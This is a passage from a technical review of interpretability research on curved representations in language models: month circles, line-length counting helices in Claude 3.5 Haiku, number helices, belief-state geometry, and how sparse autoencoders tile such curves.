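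Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from months appearing together in text. They set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if any two months appeared together only by chance. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, although deleting real sentences would change other word counts too. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months, again without "May", still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the deleted associations.

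The information survives in other words. December and January both occur near "ski", while July and August occur near "beach", so the months can be put in order without ever meeting each other. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each seasonal word i has a peak time t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is largest at zero and falls off symmetrically on both sides. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives an association that depends only on the gap between their peaks. The table for all seasonal words is therefore circulant, and the eigenvalues of its waves grow in proportion to the number of such words. Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries, which hardly affects waves that hundreds of words support.

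The number of dimensions also matters, because embeddings with fewer dimensions than there are words keep only the strongest waves, including the seasonal ones. If they had as many dimensions as words, they could reproduce the deleted entries as zeros.

To check this explanation, Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again without month pairs, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months appeared in no clear order.

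### When interference between features helps

Prieto and colleagues argue that interference between features can be useful when the features are correlated, and that this leads to circular arrangements. In the standard account of superposition, interference is noise that the network must suppress.

Their bag-of-words experiment, BOWS, uses the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and is a list f of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which words appear. A small network compresses this list into m numbers and tries to rebuild it:

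f̂ = ReLU(WᵀW·f + b)

Each word's column in W is its direction in the compressed space. The researchers study this network itself and know its features in advance, which distinguishes it from a sparse autoencoder.

The rebuilt value for one word is the squared length of its own direction, if the word is present, plus its dot products with the directions of all the other words present. In the best two-dimensional compression of perfectly cyclic data, the months are spaced evenly around a circle, and the dot product of two months is one sixth of the cosine of the angle between them. If only "December" appears, its rebuilt value is 0.17 (ignoring the constant b), far below the target of 1. If "November" and "January" appear too, each adds 0.14 and the value rises to 0.46. The value for "June" is then −0.46, which the ReLU turns into zero. The neighbouring months thus serve as evidence for December,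 which is useful when neighbours tend to appear together.

In the trained network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months in which they are common. When "Christmas" was the only word in a sample, its rebuilt value was about 0.2. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Christmas", interference from other words brought this value closer to 1. The weekdays formed a circle in a second collection of web text. A two-layer transformer that Prieto and colleagues trained to list all the words in its input so far also arranged the months in a circle.

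Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, should favour such arrangements. If a network keeps its features apart and filters out interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the sum is about 10,000 for 10,000 words. A network that uses the correlations to project everything onto m shared dimensions needs a sum of only m, which is 1,000 here. The clearest evidence comes from clusters of related words, such as sports terms or names, which weakened when Prieto and colleagues enlarged the compressed space from 200 to 800 dimensions and reappeared when they added weight decay.

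The circle disappears when the network has enough dimensions. In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial features and cyclic correlations, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. It placed them in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and gave each its own perpendicular direction when it had twelve. The months in the Wikipedia data also became perpendicular as the number of dimensions grew, and they needed fewer dimensions than the Roman numerals, which are rarer.

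The two theories differ on whether the circle depends on limited space. Word embeddings keep the circle even in many dimensions because their task is to reproduce associations between words. The BOWS network only has to copy its input. Separate directions do this best, so it uses the circle to save space. A language model has to predict text, and December and January appear in similar contexts, so keeping the two months close may help it even if it has room to separate them.

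### Chords and stars

The months are a special case of a general result. Storan and colleagues consider any group of symmetries, meaning a set of moves, such as shifting all months by the same number of places, that can be combined and undone. If the associations between words stay the same under every move, the group determines which waves can appear in the embeddings, while the strength of each wave depends on the text.

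One example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetries are transposition, which shifts every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which swaps major and minor chords in a mirror image. A table with these symmetries explained 82% of the variation in how often chords occurred near each other. The strongest wave was one of the faster ones, turning 150° with each semitone, so C major and C sharp major are nearly opposite, while G major, seven semitones above C, is only 30° from C major. This arrangement is the circle of fifths. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones. A cyclic set of words can therefore form a circle in an order other than the obvious one if the text links distant members more strongly than neighbours.

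The symmetry for stars and constellations is rotation of the sky, and the waves are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere. In Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, the activations for 188 celestial objects matched the simplest of these waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, against 0.12 by chance. The evidence that this pattern comes from text is weaker. Embeddings from four stargazing guides reached 0.55, against 0.22 by chance, but Storan and colleagues had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their word counts already tracked distance in the sky. The 17 million words of Wikipedia showed no such pattern. They suggest that the pattern is clearer in the model because it was trained on far more stargazing text than the guides contain. They also caution that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

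### Distance along the curve

If the months lie on a curve, do distances in activation space correspond to distances in the calendar? Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which they do. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance d between any two of them. For the days of the year, d is the number of days between two dates, going the shorter way round. They assume that each value has its own unit vector, that nearby values have nearby vectors, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance:

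cosine similarity = g(d²), where g falls as d grows from zero

Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are a straight-line distance of √(2 − 2c) apart. Here c = g(d²), which is about 1 + g′(0)·d² when d is small, so the straight-line distance is about √(−2g′(0)) · d. A path along the representation manifold consists of many such small steps, so its length is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path through the feature's values. The length of the shortest path along the manifold between two representations is therefore proportional to the distance between their feature values.

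The theorem does not give the same guarantee for the cosine similarity of distant values. If we keep the first two pairs of waves from the twelve-month example, months three apart have a similarity of −0.45 and months six apart have −0.11. By this measure, January is more similar to July than to April, even though July is twice as far from January along the curve. Modell and colleagues saw a similar discrepancy for dates in an OpenAI embedding model. Cosine similarity did not track calendar distance for dates that were far apart, but distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them.

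Their other tests gave less clear results. The match was weak for colours on a colour wheel. GPT-2's representations of twentieth-century years did not fit a scale with equal steps, because recent years were further apart. They fitted well (a correlation of 0.99) only after Modell and colleagues switched to a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. Since the researcher chooses the distance, a good fit found after changing the scale is weaker evidence than a predicted one. Modell and colleagues also had to reduce the OpenAI embeddings to their first few principal components, and they found clear structure in the components they left out.

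Another proposed explanation for curved shapes is that they are useful to later layers. If a value lies on a straight line, a linear function can read off only the value itself. If the line curves through more dimensions, linear functions can also read off the value's square, cube and higher powers, so the next layer has more information it can use directly. This is compatible with the statistical explanation, since a shape that text statistics produce may also be useful to later layers.

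### Where a shape comes from and whether the network uses it

Prieto and colleagues describe the circles in their small transformer as a "byproduct of compression". They argue that such circles need not count against the linear representation hypothesis, because each word in BOWS has its own one-dimensional feature by design, and these features still form a circle. A linear function could recover the months from the network's compressed state almost perfectly (R² of 0.98). This would be impossible if the months were arranged in a plane, so the circle is part of an arrangement with more than two dimensions.

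A purely statistical origin for the circle is compatible with the earlier finding that later layers read the starting day or month from the circle's plane. Training changes all the layers of a language model together, so later layers can come to depend on any regularity in the earlier ones, whatever produced it. Karkada and colleagues, who give the most detailed statistical explanation of the circle, also write that representations matter because models use their geometry.

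Circles can also arise without word statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, with every pair of numbers appearing together equally often. The numbers still formed circles because the task requires sines and cosines, as in Nanda's network. When they removed only the sine and cosine directions, accuracy fell from 100% to 3%. To tell the two kinds of circle apart, they suggest checking whether the shape matches the correlations in the data. This check is inconclusive for a language model's circle of months, because the correlations are present and the model also has to answer questions about dates.

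Results on numbers show that a pattern can come from the data and be of little use. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers in the number embeddings of every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. But a linear probe could identify a number's last digit well in a transformer (a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect) and only at chance level in an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, even though the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the pattern remained in the transformer but the probe fell to chance. They leave open whether weekdays and months can also show a repeating pattern that a linear probe can't use to tell them apart.

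Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested more directly whether a shape's origin predicts its use. They studied addition and multiplication in three language models and asked whether each shape belonged to the quantity they had probed or was inherited from a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the last digit of the answer, so a shape found for the last digit may really belong to that product. They removed the related quantities from the activations and checked whether the evidence for the shape got stronger. By this test, 81% of 1,330 shapes were inherited. Interventions on inherited shapes changed the output about as often as interventions on the others, which shows that a shape can be secondary and still affect the answer. These shapes were inherited from another quantity in the same model, rather than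 from a pattern in the training text, so the result bears on the month circle only by analogy.

The prompt can also override the order learned in training. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the only valid order of the weekdays was a scrambled one. They then compared the distances between the days' activations with the distances between days placed on a ring, in both the scrambled and the usual order. At the last token of the prompt in Gemma-31B, the correlation was 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the usual one. The usual order was still present at the weekday token itself, and smaller models often kept it throughout. When David and Fomin replaced one day's activation with another's in the large models, the answer changed to the day that followed the replacement in the scrambled order. Like the earlier interventions on weekdays, this shows where the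 models read the day but not how they find the next one. The new arrangement is the stronger result, because word statistics from training cannot explain an order that exists only in the prompt.

Researchers could test whether the month circle helps with calculation by altering the training text so that the circle never forms, then asking the model questions about months. Fu and colleagues did something similar for numbers, and the transformer trained on randomised numbers was slower to learn long addition afterwards. For months, researchers would have to scramble the seasonal words as well as delete the sentences that mention two months. A model trained on such text would also lack much other knowledge about the year, so any drop in its scores would be hard to interpret.

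## Curved representations of counts, numbers and probabilities

The months give only twelve points on their circle, and it is doubtful whether anything lies between the weekdays. There is less doubt for a quantity with many values, such as the number of characters in a line of text, because real values lie close together all along the curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of such a quantity. It examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line.

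### Counting the characters in a line

Old emails, court rulings and many other documents have a maximum line width. To predict the next token in such a document, a model must compute whether the next word fits on the line, although its input doesn't state how long any token is. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" (42 characters). The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters including the space, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

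Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku put the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. To find how Haiku represents the character count, they averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 points. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these points. In the first three components, the points lie in order of count along a twisting curve that resembles a helix.

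They first noticed the count through a dictionary learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of the dictionary's elements respond to the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. At most counts, two of them are active. Activations rebuilt from these ten elements alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near the elements.

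A linear probe alone would have missed the curve. After layer 1, such a probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. That result fits a single direction, but it also fits a helix, where height alone is enough to determine how far along the curve a point lies.

Two interventions show that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. When Gurnee and colleagues set it to zero in one early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. They then altered the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt with

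a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation of all tokens with count c. They made this change at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Each μ_c is an average of activations that the model produces by itself, so unlike steering between weekdays, this test doesn't depend on invented points.

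Attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, build the curve in the first two layers. Each important head in layer 0 writes almost along a single direction, and only the sum of the heads' outputs forms the curve. A head estimates how many tokens have passed since the last newline, multiplies by roughly four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The five main heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97. Even so, probes trained to predict the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

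Gurnee and colleagues used this account to predict what would confuse the model. Some of the heads that attend to the last newline also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt disrupted the prediction of a newline, which had a probability of 0.79 before. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect, and the few that were seriously disruptive came mainly from code. The disruption was correlated with how much attention the string drew away from the newline.

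### What a curve offers that a straight line does not

Activations are noisy, so the model can distinguish neighbouring counts only if their vectors are far enough apart. On a straight line, 150 counts spaced δ apart span 149δ, and the vectors for the highest counts have to be very long. Transformers handle such vectors badly, partly because they rescale activations to a standard size before each step. A curve can fit the same counts into a small space by winding back and forth.

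The table compares four ways of storing the counts from 1 to 150 in vectors no longer than 1. The third uses two circles of radius 0.71 in perpendicular planes. Over the whole range, the position goes round one circle once and the other five times.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
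| A slow circle and a fast circle | 4 | 0.151 |
| A separate direction for each count | 150 | 1.414 |

Four dimensions thus separate neighbouring counts about eleven times better than a line does. (A real code would stop short of a full turn on the slow circle, so that 150 doesn't end up next to 1.)

The price is some confusion between distant counts, because the fast circle returns to the same point every 30 characters. The cosine similarity of two counts n characters apart is

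½ · cos(2.4° · n) + ½ · cos(12° · n)

This is 1 when n is 0, falls to −0.10 at 15 and climbs back to 0.65 at 30. Gurnee and colleagues observed a milder version in Haiku, which they call ringing. A probe for one count responds to neighbouring counts, hardly at all to counts further away, and slightly more to counts further still. They show that limited space produces this pattern, because the network keeps only the few strongest waves, as in the calculation for the months. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all others, and the points again settled into a rippled curve.

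Bending the line also lets a linear probe respond most strongly to a single count, such as 42, which no linear probe can do on a straight line. The curve needs more than one dimension, but it makes individual values easier to read linearly.

### Twisting one curve against another

The newline tokens hold a second curve, which represents the width of the line each one ends. To find how much room is left, the model has to compare the count at the current token with the width stored at an earlier newline. An attention head can do this by multiplying the current token's vector by one learned matrix and the newline's vector by another. The dot product of the results determines how strongly the head attends to the newline.

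These matrices can rotate one curve relative to the other. Suppose the count i and the width k both lie on a circle, with an angle of α per character. If the head turns the count forward by ε characters, the dot product is

cos(α · (k − i − ε))

The dot product is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the count i and the line width k were each represented by a single number, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. That product is 2,100 both for a count of 42 in a line of 50, where 8 characters remain, and for a count of 30 in a line of 70, where 40 remain. A head could still obtain k − i by combining each number with a constant, but that score would rise steadily with the remaining space and could not peak at a chosen distance.

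Gurnee and colleagues found several heads of this kind, which they call boundary heads. One aligns each count with a slightly larger line width, so it attends to the newline when the line is almost full. Its output is similar when 5 and when 17 characters remain, so that output alone doesn't determine the distance. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets and are most informative over other ranges. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but the outputs of three heads add up to an evenly spaced curve in a plane, which captures 92% of the variation in the number of characters remaining. Removing this plane again mainly harmed newline prediction, and changing the position in it altered whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

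In the last step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, the representations of these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and are only moderately curved. If they were perfectly straight, r remaining characters and a word of length w would add up to the point (r, w), and the line w = r would separate the words that fit from those that don't. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" and its space are at (8, 9), which doesn't fit, and "tin" and its space are at (8, 4), which does. A flat boundary fitted to the average activations distinguished real newlines from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues think this step is more complex than they could see, for instance in how the model handles words made of several tokens.

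Only the one-dimensionality claim of the linear representation hypothesis fails here. A linear probe recovers the count, and the model makes its final decision by adding the vectors for the remaining space and the next word. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of the vector in the count subspace as the model's confidence in its estimate, which is close to Olah's condition that intensity corresponds to scaling.

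### Discrete features or geometry

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same mechanism in two ways and consider both valid. In the feature description, the count is a list of ten feature strengths, and a boundary head is a large set of interactions between count features and width features. The geometric description is much shorter, with the count as a position on a curve and the head as a rotation. They call the extra detail in the feature description a "complexity tax".

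But they would probably not have found the geometry without the features. They began with probes and patching but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they had not separated line width from character count or expected the width to be stored only at newlines. Describing a curve also requires a known variable to order its points, which is easy to find for a count but difficult for most concepts.

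Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the ten features are not an arbitrary division of the curve, although some split further according to line width. On present evidence, the features are not separate states either, since the dictionary has to blend two or three of them to place a count accurately. However, Gurnee and colleagues did not measure how sensitive the model is to small movements along the curve, which is the test that favoured discrete states for the weekdays.

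### The same curve in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in open-weight models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026), a T-Tech project, tested several families of models on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best linear probe for the count (R²) | Layer of best probe | Variation in three leading components |
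|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |

The models that break lines well have a smooth, ordered curve, while GPT-2's is much less coherent. Pythia-410m does far better than the larger GPT-2 XL, so size does not explain the difference. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training text matters more. The curve usually needs about three dimensions, compared with six in Haiku, and appears in later layers. In the stronger models it makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width the researchers chose, so the period may depend on the test data. The researchers made no interventions.

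In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B represents the character count at layer 5. Removing the three leading components of this representation sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They also trained a small set of additional weights to move the layer-5 activations towards an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. On lines of up to 300 characters, this reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

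This is good evidence that the helix matters for the task, but most of the improvement must have come from changes elsewhere in the activations. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell just slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Ordinary training also helped more than helix training, though it left the helix almost as irregular as before. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variation at the start, 73% after ordinary training and 93% after helix training. The same thing happened with month arithmetic. Training on the geometry raised the model's accuracy from 36% to 73%, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37%.

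Counting mechanisms of this kind may be common. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the same geometric pattern in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model uses this pattern to track how many tokens remain before a target, for example when writing a sentence of a fixed length.

The evidence from other ordered quantities is weaker. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, code indentation, table position and number size in three open models. They report one-dimensional curves for bracket depth and table columns, but one principal component holds more than 90% of the variation in these cases, so the points lie nearly on a straight line. In Gemma-2-2B, most of the structure in bracket depth is a contrast between depth 0 and everything else, as depths 2 to 10 have almost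 identical vectors. Number size took up four or five components and showed no clear order. Bassi and Tomar tested only whether a probe could still read each quantity after an intervention, not whether the model's output changed.

### Numbers as a helix

Numbers combine a straight line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number a in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B as

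h = C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …)

with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C assigns a direction in activation space to each of the nine terms. The number 42, for example, is at 42 on the line, at 0° on the period-2 circle, and at 144°, 72° and 151° on the others. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix.

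To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers took prompts with a wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the one the formula predicts for the right number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer and compared the increase with the effect of patching in the full, real activation for the right number. The table gives each method's effect in GPT-J as a percentage of the real activation's effect, at the best layer for each method. A value above 100% means that the replacement raised the logit more than the real activation did. The number of principal components equals the number of terms in the helix.

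| Task | Principal components | Helix | Circles without the line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation, and nearly all of that comes from the circles. The helix does worse than principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, so the models probably contain further information about numbers that the formula leaves out. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no effect, which rules out the possibility that the helix works only because nine terms can fit anything.

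Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed that the models add by rotating these helices, as in the clock procedure. They could not isolate the trigonometric step, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

The helix is evidence against one-dimensionality because no single direction holds everything that the model uses about a number. The helix also doesn't split neatly into smaller features. Its period-10 circle depends on both whether a number is even and its remainder after division by 5, and these two properties are independent if the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common. The straight part of the helix encodes a value, so scaling it changes the value instead of the intensity of a feature. For example, doubling the component for 20 gives the component for 40. Information about the number can still be read out linearly, and the formula for the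 helix is a sum.

### Probabilities over hidden states

In earlier work on probabilities, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*). A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Someone who knows its rules but sees only the tokens can calculate how likely each state is, and this list of probabilities is called the belief state.

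One of their examples repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit". At the start, an observer gives each of the three positions in the pattern a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the former is twice as likely. The observer therefore expects a random bit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is also 1, it must have been the random bit, so the next token is certain to be 0. In general, a belief state η changes after token x to

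η′ = η·T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η·T⁽ˣ⁾)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from a transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the correct belief states. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of inputs held out of the fit. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

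In Mess3, the belief state contains the same information as the probabilities of the next token, so the transformer might have represented only those probabilities. A second process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. For this process, distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much better than distances between predictions (0.31). The match with belief states required activations from all layers together.

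A fractal looks like an extreme departure from linearity, but it does little damage to the linear representation hypothesis. A linear map reads the belief state, so linear readability holds. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the vectors for the corners of the triangle, a belief state with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ lies at

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃

This is a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by a strength. The fractal is only the set of combinations of strengths that occur. The three strengths always add up to 1, so they depend on one another, and this dependence is what counts against one-dimensionality.

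*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) cautions that the hidden Markov model in this work generated the transformers' entire language, a setting far from that of English. It also cautions that a belief state is different from the arrangement of the values themselves. For example, the probability a model assigns to each month is separate from whether its representations of the months form a circle.

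Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, partly answered the first reservation. They gave six open language models, without further training, long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing the correct belief state into the subspace found by the probes left the predictions about as good as before, whereas writing in an unrelated one made them much worse. However, the strings were still artificial. The models' predictions were also typically only as accurate as those of a method that looks at the last three to five letters, so the models seem to use less information in their predictions than the probes can recover.

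### The mean and spread of a distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) present the clearest case against addition in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution. The average activations for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, form a smooth curve. So do those for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500.

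Steering in a straight line from the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 moves the mean, but the predicted distribution is far too wide at the halfway point. Steering along the curve keeps the standard deviation much closer to 100. The comparison somewhat favours the curve, because it passes through the average activation for a mean of 500, while the straight line uses only the activations at its two ends. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent reproduction that succeeded with one minor exception.

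Means can be read linearly over short stretches of the curve. Probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe that separates 300 from 350 gets worse at separating neighbouring means further along the curve, so no single direction works for the whole range.

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the displacements for changes in mean and standard deviation add. They started from the activation for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then added the displacement that changes only the mean and the one that changes only the standard deviation. The result did not match the real activation for the new combination, and they suggest that the mean and standard deviation may interact nonlinearly.

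The formula for the normal distribution shows why some interaction is necessary near the output. The logarithm of the probability of a number x is

−(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + a constant

and multiplying out the square gives the term xμ/σ², in which the mean and spread are combined. The table follows the log-odds of 600 against 500, the difference between their log-probabilities.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Log-odds of 600 against 500 |
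|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 600 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 50 | −2 |
| 600 | 50 | 2 |

Raising the mean adds 1, and halving the standard deviation subtracts 1.5. If the two changes were additive, the last row would be −0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = −1, and the model would assign 500 a higher probability than 600 even though the mean is 600. The final activations map linearly to the logits apart from a rescaling, so activations that added in this way would produce roughly this error.

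Composition as addition therefore fails if the mean and the spread are two separate features. It might hold for other variables, much as the representation of the Othello board turned out to be linear once researchers described the board from the current player's side. The log-probability is a sum of one term proportional to μ/σ² and another proportional to 1/σ², so vectors for these two quantities could add correctly. Sarfati and colleagues did not test that pair. It cannot fully explain the representation, because at a fixed standard deviation μ/σ² is proportional to the mean. The activations for different means would then lie on a straight line, and steering halfway along it would not widen the distribution.

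## What sparse autoencoders recover from a curved representation

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve Haiku uses to represent character counts as ten separate dictionary elements, each active over its own range of counts. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a curve accurately this way, but its list of elements doesn't show that the ten belong together. This affects how researchers count and label features, and some have built tools that look for whole subspaces or curves rather than single elements.

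### Covering a circle with fixed directions

Take a circle of radius 1 around the origin of a plane. If strengths can be negative, two perpendicular elements are enough. The point at 200°, for example, is −0.94 × (1, 0) − 0.34 × (0, 1). In a standard sparse autoencoder strengths can't be negative, so two elements reach only the wedge between them. Three elements, at 0°, 120° and 240°, reach every point, because each point lies in a wedge between two of them. (An autoencoder that also shifts its origin can manage with two, as in the small experiments by Engels and colleagues.)

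Three elements allow perfect reconstruction, but more elements lower the sparsity penalty. Reconstructing the point at 60° requires a total strength of 2 with these three elements, but only 1 if the dictionary has an element at 60°. The table gives averages over the whole circle for evenly spaced elements.

| Elements | Sum of strengths for exact reconstruction | Squared error if only the nearest element is active |
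|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

With 24 elements, an autoencoder can use a single element for each input on a circle and lose less than 1% of the squared length on average. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders of different sizes on such a circle. In larger autoencoders, each element covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of elements covered the circle.

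### Capturing a curve and tiling it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* defines what it would mean to recover a curve as a single object. An autoencoder captures a representation manifold at precision ε if one fixed, small group of elements reconstructs every point x on it to within ε:

‖x − (z₁(x)·D₁ + … + z_k(x)·D_k)‖ ≤ ε

Here D₁ to D_k are the elements, z₁(x) to z_k(x) are their strengths, and k is at most the number of dimensions the manifold spans, such as two for a circle and three for a helix. In this global way of representing a curve, the group of elements spans the whole subspace, and their strengths trace out the curve within it.

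Bhalla and colleagues prove that low reconstruction error implies capture when the dictionary contains k elements that span exactly the right subspace and every pair of elements in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. The three-element solution above breaks this limit because its elements have a similarity of −0.5, and so do the 24 elements, whose neighbours have a similarity of 0.97. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with a search procedure that allows negative strengths. The theorem therefore covers a favourable case, and we can infer little from it about what training will produce.

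The local way is tiling, in which different elements cover different parts of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, the parts barely overlap, so the active element switches from one to the next along the curve. In dilution, several overlapping elements are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually. Dilution is harder to interpret because many elements carry the same information and no small group is sufficient.

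They first tested these ideas on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was a sum of points from four manifolds. They trained autoencoders with 512 elements and varied the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25. Capture was best at about four active elements and worse with fewer or more, and allowing many active elements led to dilution. Even the best capture was probably only partial, because the manifolds span 2.6 dimensions on average, so representing four of them in full would take ten or eleven active elements.

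They then trained five common autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 elements each. The test concepts included colours, temperatures, ages, years and weekdays. For each concept, they added elements one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which places these autoencoders in the dilution regime.

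That result is an average over concepts and designs, so it doesn't show whether one design came closer to capture than the others. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest strengths, divided the space around the weekdays by angle, while autoencoders with a standard penalty on the sum of strengths divided it with straight boundaries.

### Labels and steering

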